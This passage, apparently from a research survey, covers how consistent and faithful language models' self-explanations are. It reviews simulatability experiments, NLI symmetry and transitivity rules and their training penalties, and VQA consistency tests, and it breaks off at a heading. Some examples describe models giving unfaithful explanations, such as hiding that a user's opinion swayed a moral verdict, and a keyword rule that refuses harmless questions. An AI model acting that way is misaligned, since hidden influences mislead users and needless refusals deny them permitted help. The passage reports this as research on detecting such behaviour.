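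They also counted highly misleading explanations, those with which all five observers predicted the wrong answer. The share was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. These shares are the closest figures to a rate of contradiction in these studies of large language models. None of the studies reports how often two explanations contradict each other, so their results can't be compared with the 12.88% for WT5-base.

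Some predictions failed because the models can give different answers to the same question. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions many times. An observer who always predicted the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

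### What the observer learns from an explanation

An explanation can help an observer without describing what produced the answer, because it may contain useful information about the subject or remind the observer of considerations most models share. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The substitute explanations were less useful for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

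They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the difference is small. Borrowed explanations gave observers between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned did not depend on the model explaining itself.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three smaller models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. An explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But when GPT-5-mini used the Llama model's chain of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the share still rose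 by 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, such as the fact that it never mentions what the question asks about.

People may benefit less from explanations than language models do when predicting a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions of general knowledge. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the comparison as an example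 of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer.

Two language models that took the same test gained much more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger and 30 for the weaker. They could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model acting as observer can bypass the explanation. A high score from such an observer is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the model better.

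### Training models to be predictable

Since an observer's success is easy to score, researchers can also train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the model answered each question with and without an added cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. An observer model then read the chain of thought the model produced with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue.

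If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the observer predicted correctly. Training then made the successful versions more probable and the unsuccessful ones less probable. Success depended on the model's answer to a second question, a comparison that ordinary training on single answers never includes.

Hase and Potts scored the observer on how often it noticed that a cue had changed the answer and how often it correctly judged that a cue had made no difference. The combined score for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 percentage points across four collections of questions. On SNLI, the observer noticed 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting alone was much less effective. On another collection, the trained Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher than the untrained model with the best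 of several prompts, one of which described the test.

The improvement was mostly limited to cues of this kind. When the cue counted against an answer, for example by labelling it incorrect, the score for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. This raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not at all on one general knowledge test. Training on cues did not help with ordinary changes, nor did training on ordinary changes help with cues.

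In two of the four collections with ordinary changes, the observer predicted better because the model's answers had changed, while the chain of thought had become no more useful. The observer improved even when it saw only the model's first answer, which Hase and Potts attribute to more consistent answers. A rise in simulatability can therefore come from more consistent answers, more informative explanations, or both, and telling these apart requires a comparison with an observer that sees no explanation.

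In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained on a wider range of behaviour. They had a language model look through other models' responses to real users, pick out something odd and run experiments to find its cause. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, which suggests that the names had caused it.

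The team turned each experiment into a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the description, and trained models to answer such questions about their own responses. The models improved on behaviours and sources of prompts not seen in training, and on tests with planted cues. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results. A model can therefore learn to predict the effect of a specific change without reliably learning to say what caused its answer.

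### Unfaithful explanations and faulty decisions

Camburu and colleagues could not tell whether a contradiction came from an unfaithful explanation or a faulty decision. Researchers can sometimes find out by changing one part of the input. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and explained that the offence was minor. Without her opinion in the prompt, the model said it was wrong. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, because it didn't mention her opinion, which had decided the answer.

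The decision was arguably faulty too, because the woman's opinion is a poor reason to change a moral verdict. After training, the model still answered no, but its explanation was now accurate: "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Hase and Potts intended this result, since their method rewards a model for admitting what influenced it, whether or not the influence was good. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives a simpler example of an accurate explanation for a bad rule: "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". An observer could predict this model's refusals perfectly, but it would refuse harmless history questions that contain the word.

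A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.2's two answers fit two accounts. The model may have spared the women in both dilemmas without ever using the principle it stated, which would make its explanation unfaithful. Or it may have used that principle in the first dilemma and a different one in the second. Its first explanation would then be faithful, and the problem would be that it applied different principles to cases that differ only in sex.

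Mayne and colleagues count such a failure as unfaithfulness, but that assumes the model decides similar cases in the same way, which is what a consistency test is meant to check. Testing GPT-5.2 on more versions of the dilemma would show whether it regularly spares women, but not what produced its answer on one occasion.

The observer may also fail to predict a model's answer because they lack knowledge. Mayne and colleagues cite a model that concluded a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer must know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer might not include that weight.

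Asking for a narrower explanation avoids some of this. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2, which had rejected a job applicant, to make a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer. The model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science and, in a new conversation, accepted the edited résumé, so it had correctly predicted the edit's effect. A second rejection would have shown less, because a differently worded request might have produced an edit that worked. The successful edit does not prove that the biology degree caused the rejection, since a computer science degree might have outweighed some other weakness.

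In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) kept the question the same but inserted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's chain of thought, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model pointed out a mistake and gave that as its reason for changing course. The inserted argument also had to change the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly on the first condition.

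This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but its definition of faithfulness is debatable. If a model spots the inserted mistake, says so and returns to its original answer, it counts as unfaithful under this definition because the argument didn't change its answer, even though its text may describe exactly what it did. The inserted argument also comes from another model, so it may affect the answer differently than the tested model's own reasoning would.

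A more direct approach is to look inside the network for what produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. They gave an observer a model's response and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, as with the renamed parameters. The observer was no more accurate with any of the tools than when reading the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the team had changed and the resulting behaviour. But when the change did alter the behaviour, one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

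## Logical rules between judgments about sentence pairs

In the 2019 study that introduced the two violation rates, Li and colleagues took networks that label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and checked whether the labels for different pairs could all be right. Unlike comparing explanations, this check needs only the labels, so it also works on networks that don't explain their answers.

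### Five rules

The simplest rule is the *symmetry rule*: P contradicts H if and only if H contradicts P. Entailment has no such rule, since "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running" but not the other way round.

Four *transitivity rules* connect the labels for three sentences, P, H and Z:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
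- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

The two rules about neutral pairs follow from the definition of "neutral". If P is neutral toward H, there is a possible situation in which both are true. If H entails Z, Z is also true in that situation, so P cannot contradict Z. If H contradicts Z, Z is false in that situation, so P cannot entail Z. Together, the four rules exclude six of the 27 ways to label the three pairs.

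Li and colleagues give an example in which P is "John is on a train to Berlin", H is "John is traveling to Berlin" and Z is "John is having lunch in Berlin". P entails H, because taking the train is a way of traveling. H contradicts Z, because someone still on the way to Berlin is not yet eating there. By the second rule, P must contradict Z. A network with a public online demonstration labeled the first two pairs correctly but did not label the third a contradiction.

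These rules have no exceptions as long as all the sentences are about the same situation, but other plausible rules do have exceptions. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits a hypothesis into simple statements and compares the label for the whole with the labels for the parts. One of its rules is that a premise that contradicts the whole must contradict at least one part. But the premise "Only one of the twins came" contradicts "Both twins came" without contradicting either part, because either twin could be the one who came. A model that labels all three pairs correctly would therefore break the rule.

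### How often the networks broke the rules

The main network in the 2019 study was BERT, which Google had first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. After further training on SNLI, it labelled 90.1% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Li and colleagues then gave it 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of captions, drawn at random from captions on the same topic in a photo collection. These were unlabelled, but the rules can be checked without labels.

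Averaged over three training runs, BERT broke the symmetry rule on 18.6% of all sentence pairs. The rule applies only to pairs that BERT labelled a contradiction in at least one order, and BERT broke it on 60.3% of those. They made up about 31% of all pairs (18.6 / 60.3).

Most of the clashes were between "contradiction" and "neutral". In the run with 16,091 violations, 13,092 were of this kind. In the other 2,999, BERT labelled the pair a contradiction in one order and an entailment in the other. Together, these labels mean that the sentences cannot both be true and that the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other.

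The transitivity rates were lower, at 4.7% of all triples and 14.9% of those to which a rule applied. The average combines rules with very different rates. The table shows one run of a BERT model trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar collection from several kinds of writing. The first column of figures is the published global rates divided by the conditional ones.

| Rule | Share of triples to which it applied | Conditional violation rate |
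|---|---|---|
| Entails + entails → entails | 4% | 16.0% |
| Entails + contradicts → contradicts | 4% | 49.6% |
| Neutral + entails → not a contradiction | 13% | 9.0% |
| Neutral + contradicts → not an entailment | 11% | 9.3% |

The two neutral rules apply most often. They are also the easiest to obey, because they exclude only one of the three labels. The rule in the Berlin example requires one particular label, and BERT broke it about half the time. The violation rate of about 46% that Li and colleagues mention at the start of their paper is for this rule alone, so it does not conflict with the 14.9%.

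They also tested an LSTM, the older kind of network that Camburu and colleagues used. With the same training data, its conditional rates were 53.6% for symmetry and 16.0% for transitivity, compared with 59.6% and 14.8% for BERT. BERT, the more advanced network, was therefore no more consistent overall.

BERT's accuracy on SNLI doesn't limit how high these rates can be, because its accuracy on the captions is unknown and may have been much lower. SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene, and *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained on such labels often wrongly label sentences about different events as a contradiction or an entailment. BERT may have made this mistake on many of the caption pairs it labeled contradictions. The symmetry rule still applies to those pairs, since a network that treats two sentences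 as describing the same scene should do so in either order.

### From a rule to a training penalty

Li and colleagues also trained BERT to follow the rules. A rule is either kept or broken, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the network's parameters change. They therefore replaced each statement in a rule with the probability that the network gives it. "A and B" becomes the product of the two probabilities, and "if A, then B" becomes

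min(1, b/a),

where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. This equals 1 when B is at least as probable as A, and falls towards 0 as B becomes less probable. The penalty is its negative logarithm.

For a labelled example, a = 1 and this is just the ordinary training penalty. For symmetry, let c(P,H) be the probability of "contradiction" when P is the premise and H the hypothesis. The rule holds in both directions, which gives

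min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P)).

At least one of the two factors is always 1, so the negative logarithm of the product is

|log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|.

If the network gives "contradiction" a probability of 80% in one order and 20% in the other, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal, whatever the correct label is. Because it depends only on the ratio, probabilities of 2% and 0.1% give a larger penalty (log 20, or about 3.0), although the network would not label the pair a contradiction in either order. Almost any pair can therefore be useful for training. With all the labels in use, the penalty was above zero for 97.6% of the unlabelled caption pairs in the first pass.

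The rule in the Berlin example becomes

max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z)),

where e is the probability of "entailment". A network that is 90% sure of the first label and 80% sure of the second, but gives "contradiction" only 10% for the third pair, gets a penalty of log 7.2, or about 1.97.

The researchers added these penalties to the ordinary one, each with its own weight. They applied the symmetry penalty to the labelled pairs and to 100,000 unlabelled caption pairs, and the transitivity penalty to 100,000 caption triples. They chose the weights for accuracy alone, and found that larger weights made the network less accurate. For a fair comparison, they also gave a second round of training to the BERT models in this table that didn't use the rules.

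| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Symmetry violations (global / conditional) | Transitivity violations (global / conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, no rules | 90.3% | 19.3% / 59.7% | 4.5% / 15.2% |
| All labels, with rules | 90.2% | 1.1% / 25.5% | 0.6% / 4.2% |
| 1% of labels, no rules | 80.3% | 32.4% / 75.0% | 3.9% / 12.8% |
| 1% of labels, with rules | 80.6% | 7.8% / 34.0% | 2.6% / 10.4% |

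The rules made BERT much more consistent with almost no loss of accuracy. BERT trained on 1% of the labels with the rules was ten points less accurate than BERT trained on all the labels without them, yet it broke the symmetry rule far less often. A network evidently learns little about symmetry from labelled examples, and it can learn symmetry without becoming more accurate.

Much of the improvement came from labelling more pairs "neutral", which seldom leads to a violation. In one run, BERT labelled 73,425 caption pairs neutral in both orders, up from 39,231. Violations of the symmetry rule fell from 16,091 to 1,302, about a twelfth as many. The number of pairs labelled a contradiction in at least one order fell to a fifth, and the remaining ones were about 40% as likely to break the rule as before.

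The rule in the Berlin example improved almost entirely because BERT produced the combination of labels that triggers it less often. Its "if" part applied to about 0.4% of triples, down from about 4%. Its conditional violation rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%, so BERT was hardly better at drawing the conclusion when the "if" part did apply.

The shift toward neutral may still have been right. Li and colleagues argue that most real-world sentence pairs are neutral, and random captions often describe different events. But the captions have no labels, so nobody can check how many of the new neutral judgments are correct.

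### People and networks on reordered pairs

A 60% violation rate would be less striking if people were just as inconsistent. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, compared people with networks on a simpler rule. They labelled one sentence "Premise:" and the other "Hypothesis:", then switched the order of the two. Each label moves with its sentence, so the question stays the same and the answer should too. In the symmetry rule, the sentences swap roles. Five native English speakers each judged 30 pairs in both orders.

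On MultiNLI, people chose the official label 77.3% of the time and gave the same answer in both sentence orders 96.0% of the time. RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, chose the official label 90.0% of the time but gave the same answer in both orders only 64.3% of the time. People made more than twice as many errors, but they usually made the same error in both orders. RoBERTa-large changed its answer on 35.7% of pairs, and each change involves at least one error. If its error rate in the familiar order was 10% across all the pairs compared, it was wrong on at least 25.7% of them in the unfamiliar order.

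A gap of 32 points is too large to put down to chance, even with a sample of only five people. It is less clear how much of the gap reflects a failure of understanding, because the networks had seen only one order in training, and a person who recognises a pair can repeat the earlier answer, whereas the network keeps no memory of it. Some networks also depended heavily on the layout. When Jang and colleagues replaced the colon after each marker with brackets, Google's T5-large gave the same answer 0% of the time on two of the five tasks. It had learned to write its answers as text, and on the new layout it produced fragments of the input instead of a label.

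Several networks were more consistent than people when judging whether paired sentences from one collection meant the same thing. People gave the same answer in both orders for 91.9% of the pairs. One of these networks, Electra-small, scored 100% by answering "equivalent" every time.

### Implication and negation in large language models

The networks in these two studies are old, and each was trained for its task. Large language models answer questions in many forms without special training, and the best of them contradict themselves much less often. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 base questions with four variations each. One base question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One variation replaces the first statement with its *contrapositive*,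 the equivalent statement "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" A third asks "Is the ground not wet?", which changes the right answer to "no".

They count a model as consistent on a family of five questions only if it gets all five right. This standard is stricter than consistency, because a model could get all five wrong without contradicting itself. But if it gets the base question right and a variation wrong, its answers must contain a contradiction. The share of families with a contradiction is therefore at least the first column of figures in the table minus the second, and at most 100% minus the second.

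| Model | Base question right | All five right | Families with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6–39.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3–13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 8.2–13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 7.5–10.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7–3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini still shows the old pattern. It answered nearly all the base questions correctly but contradicted itself in almost two families out of five. The pattern has nearly disappeared in o4-mini, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before it answers.

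Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures came from the logical changes. It answered both the base question and its contrapositive correctly in 72.4% of families, compared with 98.7% when the second version only put the base question into the passive voice. Some of the questions are very artificial, such as one that puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals". Questions with stacked negations account for 25 of the 47 families that GPT-5.4 failed, and excluding them lowers its failure rate from 13.4% to about 7%. People might well get such questions wrong too, but Gu and Chen did not test any people.

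OpenAI lets users set how much its models reason before answering. At the high setting, the share of families that GPT-5.4-mini got entirely right rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's share stayed at 86.6% because a rise from 50% to 94% on stacked negations offset a fall from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". At the high setting, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. These included 38 of the 50 double negations but only 24 of the 50 base questions, so at least 14 of these families contained a contradiction.

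These models had little difficulty with a single "not" in a yes/no question. At their default settings, they got both the base question and its negated form right in 94.6% to 99.1% of families. Models do much worse when they have to supply the answer themselves. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on prompts where adding a negation makes the original answer wrong. The models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, and the open models changed it less often the more confident they had been.

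*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) suggests why next-token training might leave this gap. A model that reads "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" learns that "alcohol" is a likely ending. The sentence doesn't directly teach it that "alcohol" is an unlikely ending for "When driving, it is safe to drink". In the paper's tests, models that had been through only this first stage of training did poorly on negation, and larger models broke some of the other rules more often than smaller ones.

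### Symmetry and order in large language models

De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, tested the symmetry rule on language models. They wrote sentence pairs based on the abstracts of mathematics papers, and 93 of the pairs were contradictions. Across five models, 49 verdicts on these 93 pairs, about one in ten, were not symmetric. That is far below BERT's 60%, but mathematicians had written these pairs to be clear contradictions, whereas BERT was tested on random captions. In 3 of 2,312 tests, a model also judged that a sentence does not entail itself.

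Transitivity also applies to order. If A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare dates and places two at a time. They estimated how many of a model's answers they would have to discard to leave a single possible order, as a percentage of the most that could be necessary. For three lists of 20 dated items, GPT-4o scored between 1.1% and 13.7% and DeepSeek-R1 between 1.1% and 9.5%. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored between 23.9% and 27.0%. GPT-4o ordered 20 American cities with no contradictions, both from east to west and from north to south. The estimates are upper bounds, because finding the smallest set of answers to discard takes too much computation.

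Reasoning before each comparison can make a model's ordering less consistent. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models which of two events in a story came first. They drew random sets of five events and measured the share of sets in which the judgments contained no cycle, such as A before B, B before C, and C before A. For DeepSeek's second chat model, the share was 93.8% when it answered directly and 81.6% when it first wrote out its reasoning. All ten models did worse on this task with written reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model may apply a different standard each time it reasons about a new pair.

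## Questions about images and passages whose answers imply one another

Li and colleagues ran BERT on unlabeled captions, so they could count its contradictions but not check whether it had understood the captions. Ribeiro and colleagues, who found the contradictory answers about one bird, started with questions that a network had answered correctly. For each one, they asked a second question whose answer follows from the first answer.

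### How one answer leads to another question

The questions came from two collections. In VQA (Visual Question Answering), people wrote questions about photographs. In SQuAD, each question is about a paragraph, and a network answers by copying a phrase from it. A program takes a question with its correct answer and produces an *implied question*, whose answer a person can work out without seeing the photograph or paragraph. For photographs, the implied questions have yes/no answers and are of three types:

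- *Equivalence*: The program turns the question and answer into a statement, and the statement into a yes/no question. "Who painted the wall?" with the answer "man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall?", and the answer must be "yes".
- *Necessary condition*: The program asks about something that must be true if the original answer is right. "How many birds?" with the answer "1" leads to "Are there any birds?", again with the answer "yes".
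- *Mutual exclusion*: The program swaps the answer for one that can't also be right. "What room is this?" with the answer "bathroom" leads to "Is this a kitchen?", with the answer "no". It finds alternatives such as "kitchen" in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Yes/no questions don't work for passages, because "yes" is usually not a phrase in the paragraph, so the program generates a question about a different part of the statement. It turns "When did Zhenjin die?" and the answer "1285" into the statement "Zhenjin died in 1285", and then into the question "Who died in 1285?" One network answered the first question correctly but answered the second with "Kublai", the name of Zhenjin's father.

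The program could produce at least one implied question for 67.3% of the VQA questions and 73.2% of the SQuAD questions.

### Do the answers really follow?

A rule that produces bad questions would make a network look inconsistent when it isn't. To check for this, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 original questions from each collection with their answers, but without the photograph or paragraph. Five workers answered each implied question, or declined if they had too little information. By majority vote, they answered 99% of the implied questions about photographs and 95% of those about paragraphs, and 97% of the answers in each group were correct. As a control, the workers also saw ordinary questions about the same photographs and paragraphs, and attempted only 13% of those about photographs and 4% of those about paragraphs.

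A few bad questions got through. For example, the program turned the answer that a cross is on top of a clock tower into "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?" But an error rate of around 3% is far too low to explain the results below.

The check is weaker for passages because it shows only that people reach the implied answer, not that every other answer is wrong. If Denmark joined the EU in 1972, "the EU" is a right answer to "What did Denmark join in 1972?", but the paragraph might mention something else that Denmark joined that year. A network that gave that answer would fail the test without contradicting itself. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer passes if it shares any words with the implied one.

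### Consistency after a correct answer

Ribeiro and colleagues asked an implied question only if the network had answered the original correctly, so a wrong answer to a valid yes/no implied question is always a contradiction. Their consistency score is the share of these implied questions that the network answers correctly. Subtracting it from 100% gives a conditional violation rate that leaves out contradictions following a wrong original answer. For example, if a network says "2" when there is one bird and then says "no" to "Are there 2 birds?", the test doesn't count the contradiction.

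They tested three networks on photographs:

| Network | Accuracy on VQA | Equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |

After answering a question correctly, the networks got about a quarter of the implied questions wrong. BAN was more accurate than SAAA but no more consistent.

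The averages overstate the networks' consistency. In every example that the paper prints, the right answer is "yes" for equivalence and necessary conditions and "no" for mutual exclusion. If the examples are typical, a network that always said "yes" would score 100% on equivalence and necessary conditions and 0% on mutual exclusion. Its average would be about 76%, slightly higher than that of any of the three networks. (This calculation weights each type by the share of original questions it covers, which reproduces the published averages to within a point.) The networks' low scores on mutual exclusion suggest that they leaned toward "yes", though they did not always say it. Saying "yes" also scores well on some VQA questions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it is the correct answer to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a".

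The models did worst on mutual-exclusion questions in which the program adds one to a correct count, such as "Are there 2 birds?" for a picture with one. Consistency on these "n+1" questions was 35.3% for SAAA, 32.2% for BAN and 22.4% for Count, which has a component designed for counting objects. Guessing would give 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues think the cause is probably that numbers are far rarer in VQA's questions than in its answers. That alone would explain scores near 50%, but lower scores also require a preference for the wrong answer, which a tendency to answer "yes" would produce.

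For passages, the four networks' average consistency ranged from 70.9% to 72.9%. A network can't score well here by always giving the same answer, because it has to find the right phrase. All four did worst when the implied question asked for the object of a verb, as in "What did Denmark join in 1972?", with scores of 65.9% to 69.3%. Only about 12% of SQuAD's training questions have this form, while 53% ask about the subject. But scores on the two forms differed by at most five points, so a shortage of examples explains little of the overall failure rate.

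### Retraining on implied questions

If the networks failed because they had rarely seen implied questions, training on more of them should help. Ribeiro and colleagues added one implied question to the training data for each original question from which the program could make one. They then tested the retrained networks on implied questions made from other originals. For photographs, consistency rose from 72–75% to 94–95%, and accuracy on the original questions changed by less than one percentage point.

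They also showed crowd workers questions and their answers, without the photographs, and had them write new yes/no questions that the answers settle. The workers wrote 3,277 questions, some of kinds that the program never produces, including negations, numbers written as words, comparisons such as "more" and "less", and questions that need some general knowledge, such as that double-decker buses have two levels. On these questions, consistency rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%.

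Retraining removed about four fifths of the contradictions on the program's questions but only a tenth to a fifth of those on the workers' questions. A network that had learned the relation, for example that if a room is a bathroom it is not a kitchen, should apply it however someone phrases the question. These networks seem mostly to have learned to answer the kind of questions the program writes. The wording of those questions may even give away some answers, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not test how well a network could answer them without the photograph.

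Some of the gap must have other causes. A network that hasn't learned what a double-decker is will fail the question about levels even if it handles implication perfectly. All three networks also improved a little on the workers' questions, so the training helped somewhat beyond the program's own patterns. SAAA also became more consistent on GQA, a separate collection of computer-generated questions about photographs, with its score rising from 59.3% to 64.7%.

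Retraining helped less with passages. Consistency on the program's questions rose from 71–73% to 79–82%. On 1,027 questions written by crowd workers, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 5.2 points.

Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, found much the same gap a few months later. In their dataset, ConVQA, a program generated some of the questions from templates, and people wrote others that require common sense, such as whether a vegetarian pizza has pepperoni on it. They counted a set of related questions as consistent only if a network answered all of them correctly. The network did so for 36.3% of the template sets and 26.1% of the human-written ones. Training on both kinds raised consistency on the template sets to 54.7% but lowered it on the human-written sets to 24.7%. The network got 60% of the human-written questions right, and with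 about 3.5 questions per set, independent errors would have left only 17% of sets fully correct, so the 26.1% is not itself a sign of unusual inconsistency.

### Penalising contradictions between answers

Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining still scores each answer separately. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, added a penalty that compares two answers, much as Li and colleagues had done for sentence pairs. Suppose answer 1 implies answer 2, and the network gives them probabilities π₁ and π₂. The penalty is

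−(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂.

The penalty is zero if the network gives answer 1 a probability of 0% or answer 2 a probability of 100%, because neither case allows a contradiction. If the network gives answer 1 a probability of 90% and answer 2 a probability of 20%, the penalty is about 3.3.

The gains were small. For the LXMERT network, the share of implications without a contradiction rose from 76.2% to 78.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. This share counts all implications, including those where the network didn't give answer 1, so it can't be compared directly with Ribeiro and colleagues' scores. The method was handicapped because the training data had no labels showing which answers implied which. A second model had to predict these labels, and it got only 79% of a set of test pairs right.

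The researchers also tried reversing the second answer in every pair that this model flagged as a contradiction. The share of pairs without a contradiction rose to 87.6%, but accuracy fell to 65.8%, because the second answer was often the correct one.

Other networks of this generation often gave the same answer to a question and its negation. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) tested six networks on pairs of questions such as "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?" The right answers are opposites, but the networks gave opposite answers to only 18% to 28% of such pairs.

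### Small multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, have replaced these networks. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, May 2026) tested 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the InternVL, Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question about a picture, then was asked about each option separately and had to say whether it was right. Since only one option is correct, a consistent model should say "yes" to the option it chose and "no" to the rest.

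The table shows the model that did best at multiple choice on each of four tests. NegBench's questions are about everyday photographs and include negations, while ConBench and MMMU cover a wider range of reasoning and knowledge.

| Test | Model | Chose the right option | Accepted it and rejected the others | Contradictions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench (COCO photos) | InternVL-3.0-8B | 93.2% | 54.1% | 39% |
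| NegBench (VOC2007 photos) | InternVL-3.0-8B | 95.4% | 70.3% | 25% |
| ConBench | Qwen3.0-VL-8B | 76.5% | 21.4% | 55% |
| MMMU | InternVL-3.5-8B | 57.7% | 26.5% | 31% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. If a question has only one right option, a model's answers conflict when it chooses that option but misjudges at least one option separately. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't always meet this condition.

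These figures look worse than those from 2019, but the test is also harder because the model has to judge every option correctly. On the COCO photos, InternVL-3.0-8B did this for at most 58% of the questions it had answered correctly. With four options and independent errors, answering each yes/no question correctly 87% of the time would produce that figure. A model that always said "yes" would have done well on the 2019 average but would score zero here.

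Saying "yes" too often is still part of the problem. Gu and colleagues found that the less consistent models tended to accept more than one option. Newer versions were not always more consistent. From InternVL-3.0 to 3.5, multiple-choice accuracy on ConBench rose from 71.5% to 74.5%, but the share of questions with every option judged correctly fell from 44.2% to 18.8%.

The main purpose of the study was to find a score that needs no answer key. For each option k, let M be the probability that the model chooses it in the multiple-choice question, Y the probability that it accepts k when asked separately, and N the probability that it rejects the most tempting of the other options. The score for the question is the largest value, over all options, of

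√(M × √(Y × N)).

If a model chooses an option with 90% probability and accepts it with 90% probability, but also accepts another option with 80% probability, then N is 20% and the first option's score is about 0.62.

A model's average score on a test correlates strongly with a combination of the two accuracy columns in the table, at 0.92 or more across models on these four tests. This is partly by design, because the score and the combined accuracy are calculated from the same answers. The score's correlation with multiple-choice accuracy alone was only about 0.55 on ConBench and 0.54 on MMMU. A model that makes the same mistake in both formats also gets a high score.

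### Larger models

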